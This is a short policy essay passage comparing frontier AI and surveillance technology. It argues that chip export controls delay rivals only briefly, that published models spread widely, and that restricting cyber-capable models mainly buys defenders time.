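People who think frontier AI is easier to contain than cameras point to its supply chain. Many companies make cameras, but only a few can train a leading model, and those few depend on chips that governments can license and customs officers can count. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The US government had similar leverage over Sandvine because the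 company depended on American suppliers.

But a nine-month lag, though long in this field, is short for a ministry planning a surveillance system. And although only a small number of developers train these models, anyone with enough chips can run one once Moonshot or Amazon publishes it. American controls on closed models would not stop a foreign agency from downloading Ergo.

Each position is therefore right about a different kind of product. For surveillance, one developer's refusal mostly just keeps that developer from contributing to the abuse, because cheaper models can already do much of what surveillance requires. For a capability that only the newest closed models have, such as breaking into a well-defended network, a restriction can delay attackers by several months and give defenders time to prepare.

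Frontier AI differs from surveillance most clearly in who gets hurt. When a Spanish or Chinese company sells a surveillance system in Ahmedabad or Islamabad, people there live with the consequences, while people in the exporting country are largely unaffected. A frontier model that finds software flaws can be used to attack hospitals and banks in the country that restricted it. A government that blocks a spyware sale at least avoids complicity, even if another seller steps in. If it restricts a model to protect its own networks, the restriction fails as soon as an attacker gets an equivalent model, unless defenders have used the time to secure them.
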